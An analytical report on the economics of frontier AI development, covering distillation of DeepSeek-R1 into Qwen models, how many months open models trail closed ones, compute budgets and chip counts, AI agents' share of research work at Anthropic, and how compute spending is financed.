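DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 written examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass over that text with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $1,300 at V3's rate. Epoch AI gives the results:

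| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation transferred mathematical ability far better than scientific knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter student beat DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, 55.5% to 39.2%, but scored ten points lower than V3 on GPQA. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude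 on MATH. A developer that quoted only the MATH result would greatly exaggerate how close its model was to R1.

Those savings also depend on a student model that someone else has already paid to pre-train. Epoch AI's model database lists Qwen2.5-14B at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of V3's compute. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version on the same amount of text, training it took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3. Distillation then gave these models R1's way of reasoning for very little additional money.

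There is less evidence for savings across many skills at once. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and so about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation was only one part of the training recipe, so Epoch AI estimates that it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

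Closed developers object to rivals distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale to train their own models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each had 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At $10 per million tokens, the price of GPT-6.2 Sol's output, that much text would cost $1 million. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

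US agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Such accusations are hard for outsiders to check. Some analysts compare how often models use particular words and phrases, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this comparison, partly because there are similar hints that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

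The method does better on Epoch AI's test than invention or copying, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Its main drawback is that it depends on the teacher. The student tends to pick up the teacher's style and errors along with its skills, and training can't start until the teacher is available. A leading company can withhold its best model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and still use that model to train its own smaller ones.

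As Lambert argues, a developer that wants reliable reasoning in many settings probably also has to run its own reinforcement learning, because examples of a teacher model's success don't let the student model practise recovering from its own mistakes. That brings back the cost of tasks, scoring and generated attempts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

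### How many months behind?

How far DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails the leading models depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the model in April 2026 and found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The two assessments agree fairly well on familiar public tests. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.6% for DeepSeek, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 80.8%. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, and notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The models differed more on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the ARC-AGI-2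 puzzles, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

CAISI's choice of tests deserves some suspicion because it is a US government agency and the US competes with China, but it committed to the list before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models*, an independent forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports CAISI's result. It found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Eight months is therefore the better estimate for V4.

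Other measurements cover later models or particular skills. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from Artificial Analysis's index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In July, CAISI repeated its general comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and its latest result is in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

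| Skill or index | Open-weight model | Measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| General capability | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| General capability | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
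| Furniture assembly from photos | Best available | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber attacks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber attacks | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 4 months | AISI |

Epoch AI's four-month figure uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-samplings of the scores. If the open model's score must simply be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in the same period was 8 index points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so closing the gap would take about seven months at that rate. These comparisons exclude closed models that developers had not released for testing, so the true lag may be longer.

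The lag shows little sign of a lasting trend. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of 4 and a high of 14. AISI put the lag for cyber attacks at 6 to 10 months during 2025. It has narrowed from that range, and AISI reports that it has broadly held since July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

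Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6% figure, which is for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. Such percentages shrink whenever the leading models approach full marks, so they are a poor guide to the lag.

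A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before DeepSeek released V4. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 at 800 on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4's.

### Can efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

DeepSeek's results support the case that a small budget is enough. GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and pre-training DeepSeek's V4 took about a seventh of that. If CAISI is right that the two models are similarly capable, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with a much smaller run. R1 was even closer to o1 on some benchmarks. For customers who need no more than the frontier ability of eight months ago, DeepSeek has caught up. V4 also cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of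 similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

The case against is that a steady lag is exactly what a steady compute gap would produce. Suppose the leader and the follower both increase their training compute g-fold a year, and both benefit from efficiency gains of e-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's earlier level after:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(g × e)

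The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts g at about 5 for the largest models. With a tenfold gap, the lag is 11 months if e is 2.7, eight months if e is 6, and five months if e is 60. The measured lags mostly fall within that range. The follower in this calculation uses the same methods as everyone else with a tenth of the compute, so a lag of four to eight months is weak evidence that efficiency has cancelled the gap. The formula also assumes that the follower learns of new methods immediately. Real followers learn of them later, so distillation or extra efficiency must be making up for the delay.

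Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different data. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, and find that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, and the compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are estimates. The direction of the result is still convincing, because Epoch AI found that American companies, which have far more compute, had built every frontier model since 2023.

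Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough. That seems right if the goal is to match the best current model. A poorer developer would need a large advantage that the leader couldn't copy. Distillation is the only such advantage with good evidence behind it, and it depends on the leader's products. The outcome also depends on whether the gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

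DeepSeek has behaved as though efficiency is not enough. Live in the Future's *DeepSeek Trained a Frontier Model for $6 Million* (2026), which summarizes coverage in the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the company raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in June 2026 and that a second round of the same size was still under way. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek has raised billions.

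According to the first account, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told potential investors in May that the company could lose momentum without money to keep its best researchers and expand its computing. A founder seeking investment has a strong incentive to say this, and the reports don't show how much of the money DeepSeek will spend on chips. But Liang reportedly put in $3 billion of his own, which suggests he believed it. The whole $7.4 billion is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

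## What can billions of dollars do that millions cannot?

A developer with $5 billion can afford a final training run a thousand times larger than a developer with $5 million can. It can also test ideas in training runs larger than most companies' final ones, survive an expensive failure, keep its best model to itself and use thousands of AI agents to help build the next one. A larger budget doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took about 16 times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta never released it.

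### Four budgets compared

In the table, 20% of every budget pays for the final run, 50% pays for trial runs, and 30% is a reserve for failed runs, synthetic data and idle chips. The 20% is close to the highest of the shares estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, while the other two percentages are assumptions. The table uses the same cost per FLOP as V3 and excludes salaries and purchased data.

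| Total compute budget | Final run | Final run's FLOP | Trial runs at $70,000 each | Cost of a test at a tenth of the final run's size | Reserve | V3-size runs the reserve could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | 6 × 10^23 | 36 | $0.1 million | $1.5 million | 0 |
| $50 million | $10 million | 6 × 10^24 | 360 | $1 million | $15 million | 2 |
| $500 million | $100 million | 6 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $10 million | $150 million | 26 |
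| $5 billion | $1 billion | 6 × 10^26 | 36,000 | $100 million | $1.5 billion | 269 |

With a $5 million budget, the final run could train a dense 7-billion-parameter model on about 14 trillion tokens. Even with no spending on experiments, $5 million would not quite pay for DeepSeek-V3's final run. A $50 million budget allows a final run with nearly twice V3's compute. A $500 million budget allows about as much compute as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and a $5 billion budget allows slightly more than its estimate for Grok 4.

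A $70,000 trial, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, costs a fourteenth as much as the smallest final run but only about one 14,000th as much as the largest. Counting trials therefore overstates how well prepared the richest developer is, since some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. If each developer instead tests at a tenth of its final run's size, half the budget pays for 25 tests in every row. A richer developer can't run more of these tests than a poorer one unless it makes its final run smaller.

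Likewise, a larger budget allows for more failed attempts only if the developer doesn't scale up the final run in proportion. At every budget, the reserve could pay for one complete repeat of the final run, with half the cost of another left over. But a developer with $5 billion could choose a $100 million final run instead of a $1 billion one. It could then fail nine times and succeed on the tenth attempt for the same $1 billion.

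The three companies that Epoch AI studied differ greatly in size, which gives some support for using the same split in every row, but none had a budget as small as the one in the first row. A small team that follows published recipes might need few trials and could spend, say, 60% of its $5 million on the final run. That would buy 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of V3's total. For the largest budget, a final-run share of 9.6%, as estimated for OpenAI, would reduce spending on the final run to $480 million.

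### Why money buys chips more easily than time

At $2 per GPU-hour, V3's 2,048 chips cost about $98,000 a day, so $5 million pays for 51 days. $5 billion would pay for 139 years on the same cluster. Spending it all on one 90-day run would take 1.16 million chips of the same kind, and the $1 billion final run in the table would take about 231,000 over the same period.

A longer run needs fewer chips, but it also ties the developer to the methods it had at the start. A rival that starts later, with better chips and methods, may finish on the same day with a better model. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, sets out the simplest version of the trade-off. Suppose a run must end at time T and can start at any time S, and chips improve at a continuous rate g per year. The amount of training the developer gets is then proportional to:

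e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor rises if the developer waits, and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

T − S = 1/g

With an estimate of 0.281 for g, which counts only progress in chips, the longest worthwhile run is 42.6 months. Including progress in training methods shortens this to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI assumes that each year chips give 1.35 times the performance per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, which together make g about 1.40. If methods improved sixfold a year, as some studies of algorithmic progress suggest, the formula would give less than six months.

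Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put the limit at under 3 months for a developer that can't upgrade its hardware during the run, and under 1.2 years for one that can. The newer estimate leaves out growth in developers' budgets, because Epoch AI now thinks engineers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

Most developers have good reason to stop well before 8.6 months. By the same formula, a three-month run achieves 67% as much effective training as the longest worthwhile run, and a five-and-a-half-month run achieves 92%. Stopping earlier also frees the chips for other work. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Even at 8.6 months, a $5 billion run would need about 400,000 chips of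 the type used to train V3.

Reinforcement learning is harder still to speed up with more chips, because each step normally starts from the model the previous step produced. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. If each step had to wait for an agent to finish a one-hour task, the run would take 14 months on a cluster of any size. Overlapping the steps, as PipelineRL does, shortens the wait.

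A rich developer can sometimes get compute sooner by renting a cluster that someone else has already built. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The price may include a large premium. Building a cluster takes longer, and larger projects take longer than smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time.

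### Power, networking and failures

An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws up to about 1,450 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, 1.16 million chips need 1.7 gigawatts. Cooling and power distribution add 10% to 70%, depending on the data centre, bringing the total to between 1.8 and 2.9 gigawatts. All the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 totalled about 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

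Newer chips reduce the problem. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on its 8-bit speed, and estimates that it draws about 2,090 watts. About 460,000 GB200s could therefore match the 1.16 million H100s while drawing a little under a gigawatt, not counting cooling.

Connecting the chips is a separate problem. V3's cluster processed about 63 million tokens in each training step, or 31,000 per chip, and the chips had to combine their results before the next step could begin. If the same step were spread over 1.16 million chips, each would process only 54 tokens and spend nearly all its time exchanging results.

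A larger model gives each chip more arithmetic to do per token, and a developer can also put more text into each training step. But beyond a certain amount, extra text in one step teaches the model less than it would in a later step, after the model has improved. If no single site has enough power, the developer has to split the run between data centres, and the connections between them are slower than those inside one building.

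The failure rate rises in proportion to the number of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip and the equipment around it interrupts a job once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 2,048 chips would then stop about once a day, while one of 1.16 million would stop every 2.6 minutes. If engineers needed ten minutes to restart the job from its last save, the larger run would make almost no progress. The engineers would need spare machines and software that can drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest.

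### Who has enough chips?

Five developers each had the equivalent of more than half a million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures cover chips used for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns them. The last column divides the central estimate by 2,048 to give the equivalent number of clusters the size of V3's. SpaceXAI is the current name for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

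| Developer | Central estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% interval | V3-size clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 850 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 770 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 580 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 490 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 300 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the three largest. The company disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI used that and Nvidia's sales mix to estimate the number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

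The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. As a rival, OpenAI has reasons to distort this number, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain why the share of spending was lower than the share of capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's computing goes to the AI laboratory rather than to advertising, cloud customers and other products.

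A 90-day run costing $5 billion would have occupied two-thirds of OpenAI's chips or nearly all of Anthropic's. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve customers, so it could not have done such a run without diverting chips from them. It has more room for one in 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year.

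### What else a large budget pays for

Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 425 copies of V3's pre-training in parallel, in roughly 54 days. A leading developer can therefore test an idea at the full size of a smaller rival's final model, and compare several versions. This matters most for methods that help more as models grow, as the Transformer did, because a developer limited to small tests could easily underrate such a method.

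Training a very large model is of limited use if the developer can't afford to run it. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, nearly eight times as many as V3, so each token takes nearly eight times the arithmetic. Even at 8 bits each, its 2 trillion total parameters would fill the memory of 25 H100s, leaving no room for data about users' conversations. Those chips cost the same when idle, which favours a company with enough customers to keep them busy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times its serving cost.

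Generating training data with a large model is also expensive. If a model of Behemoth's size generated a trillion tokens on chips running at 5% of their peak speed, the compute would cost about $7 million. That is more than the smallest budget in the table and about 0.1% of the largest. Buying a trillion tokens of GPT-6.2 Sol's output would cost $10 million, and OpenAI could refuse to sell them as training data. A developer with its own strong model avoids both the markup and the risk of refusal.

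Keeping a model private is the clearest example of what usually only a developer with billions can afford. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, so it could not earn back the training cost in the usual way. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that the run took about 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $1.7 billion at V3's cost per FLOP. A developer that spent most of its budget on its only good model usually has to release it, if only to attract customers or investors.

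### AI agents doing a developer's research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes this estimate among three measurements that would let the public follow AI development inside the company. The other two cover human oversight of agents and the allocation of computing.

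The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which breaks an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

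Anthropic used a finer list of 378 kinds of task and had Claude-based software rate each one every month. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, gives the share of work at the "leads" level as 1% in March 2026, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in August. By then AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

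In Anthropic's comparison, the software's ratings matched employees' ratings exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so the software is at least as consistent as people are. But a one-level error can still move a task into or out of the 26%, so the rapid rise since March is more convincing than the exact share.

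The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If that work took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because the work that people still do may be the hardest to speed up. In Epoch AI's own ratings, writing code and launching runs are at level 4, but choosing what to work on and dividing up the compute are only at level 1. Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

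The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Adding other companies' models to the benchmark data lowered the measured speedup from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

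Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. People also disagree about how much faster research goes when each researcher gets more done. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress in this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate, and guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough to double progress.

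About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, at Sol's price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1.3 million a day. At that rate, the smallest budget in the table would last less than four days, and the largest more than ten years. Anthropic spends less than $1.3 million a day for the same output because it pays its own computing costs instead of a customer's price. A small team can rent a few agents from the same companies, but it can't rent the models those companies keep private, and it has far fewer chips for running the experiments its agents propose.

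### Expensive disappointments

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025. *Llama 4*, a reference page on the model family, reports that Meta trained Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 GPUs. By the 6ND rule, that took at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $86 million at V3's rate, excluding experiments and post-training.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Behemoth "the highest performing base model in the world". Meta said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. Meta had reportedly planned to release it in April, then in June, then in the autumn or later. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) says the release slipped because engineers were struggling to improve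 the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine reports that some of Meta's engineers and researchers worried it would not live up to the company's public statements. *Llama 4* says Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what went wrong. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that Meta threw out 95% of one of Behemoth's data sets, compared with 50% for the smaller models, to remove text that was too easy to predict. No public evidence connects that choice to the result. Meta did get some use out of Behemoth by training Maverick partly on its outputs, though Behemoth took about 23 times as much compute as Maverick by the 6ND rule.

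A loss of $86 million would exceed the $50 million budget in the table. It would use up more than half the reserve in the $500 million budget, but only 6% of the reserve in the $5 billion one. Meta, whose new AI laboratory had roughly a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, could absorb such a loss.

OpenAI recovered from a milder disappointment, GPT-4.5. It had enough money left to change course, and GPT-5 followed six months later.

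The number of chips a company has is also a poor guide to how good its models are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, although Anthropic probably had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Google as a whole owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with agents. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates. Within a year of its release, xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with more than half the capacity that xAI's two Memphis sites had at the end of 2025.

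## How fast are costs rising, and what could slow them?

The cost of the most expensive training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on the period and the method. Total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those rates are unlikely to last until 2030. OpenAI's own projections imply much slower growth, and the two companies already use such a large share of the world's AI chips that their use can't grow faster than the supply for long.

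### Three separate trends

| Trend | Yearly growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier final run | 2.4× (90% interval 2.0–2.9) | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 2025 to 2026 (planned) | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar of purchase price | 1.5× | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
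| Rental price of a GPU-hour | 1.3× | Early 2026 | Epoch AI |

Cottier and colleagues got the first figure by fitting a line to the logarithm of the costs of 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Using cloud prices instead of amortised costs gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips raised the rate to 3.0-fold. Epoch AI's newer estimate for frontier training is 3.5-fold.

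Cost and compute grow at different rates because a dollar buys more computing each year:

growth in training compute = growth in cost × growth in FLOP per dollar

Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and the compute a dollar buys is growing 1.49-fold, so training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The older estimate of 2.4-fold annual cost growth would imply compute growth of only 3.6-fold a year. That estimate is probably lower because it averages over a longer period that includes the slower years before 2020.

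If a company that rents its computing triples its spending while chips improve at the usual rate and rental prices fall to match, it gets 4.5 times as much computing. If the price of the same computing rises by 30% instead, as GPU-hour prices did in early 2026, it gets only 2.3 times as much. That price rise may already be over, since a December page from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) carries a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

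### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

The figures for Anthropic below combine Epoch AI's total for 2023, the annual and half-year figures given earlier, and the third-quarter figure from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The 2024 figure is approximate because it comes from Kanchwala's statement that spending tripled in 2025.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Compared with a year earlier |
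|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | – |
| 2024 | About $2.4 billion | About 5.6× |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | About 3× |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | 3.8× |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion | 4.8× |

Anthropic therefore spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. Part of the increase came from higher prices rather than more computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of the quarter's expense went on the costly short-term contracts mentioned earlier. If those contracts cost twice the long-term price, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the same computing would have cost $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and spending would have grown 3.6-fold over the year instead of 4.8-fold.

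OpenAI plans to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent on computing in 2025. The Financial Times put its total spending for 2025, which went well beyond computing, at $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

All these totals include computing used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a single run. The largest run's share of the total has probably fallen. GPT-4.5, at an estimated $400 million, would have taken about 6% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2024. GPT-6 Astra, at the $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion estimated earlier, would take 2% to 4% of the budget for 2026.

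### How the forecasts from 2024 turned out

Cottier and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each year after that.

Costs at first rose faster than the trend predicted. The trend implied a record of about $310 million by July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, cost $490 million to train. But in July 2026 the record in Poleg's chart was still only about ten times GPT-4's cost, so the record had grown about 2.0-fold a year since GPT-4, at the bottom of the predicted range.

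The forecast was still probably close. The rough estimates for Astra and Claude Mythos 5 start at about $1 billion, but they use rental prices. The forecast was for amortised cost, which is usually about half as much. Astra's amortised cost would be between $0.45 billion and $1.0 billion. Confirming this would require knowing the length of Astra's run or the size of Mythos 5, and neither company has published those figures.

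Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected costs to rise faster. In 2024 he forecast that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years. The best candidate for a 2024 run of that size is GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 after perhaps three to five months of training. The central estimate of its cost is less than half of what Amodei predicted, though the upper end of the range is above $1 billion.

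Amodei's figure for 2026 looks several times too high. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, so a $10 billion run would have taken more than half of that. If OpenAI put half of a $50 billion budget into research, it would spend $25 billion. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, the shares estimated for OpenAI and MiniMax in earlier years, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would together cost $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion. Amodei said "up to", so his claim isn't strictly contradicted if the most expensive run costs less.

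Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean amortised cost. If he meant the price of the hardware, his forecast was too low. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a cluster of that size cost about $5.7 billion. The New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana cost about $35 billion.

### Can developers raise the money?

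A data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A developer that triples its capacity every year soon has to spend far more than its revenue.

The best evidence that lenders will cover the difference is Anthropic's expansion, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

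Most of that debt pays for chips. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Its lease payments from Anthropic go towards repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which sells the systems, has promised to cover any losses on $30 billion of the debt that remain after the chips are sold or leased to someone else. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no guarantee and are repaid last, wanted 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google has guaranteed part of the rent.

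Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but growth could later be limited by how much debt a few suppliers can guarantee. In the same deal, lenders accepted only an eighth of the chip debt without a guarantee. Broadcom and two investment firms want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, which would require up to about $690 billion of debt at the first deal's price.

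People who build data centres are less confident. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and puts the investment required at nearly $7 trillion. The three cloud companies depend on borrowing and have less secure income than Google or Microsoft, so capital may well be their main problem even if it isn't OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

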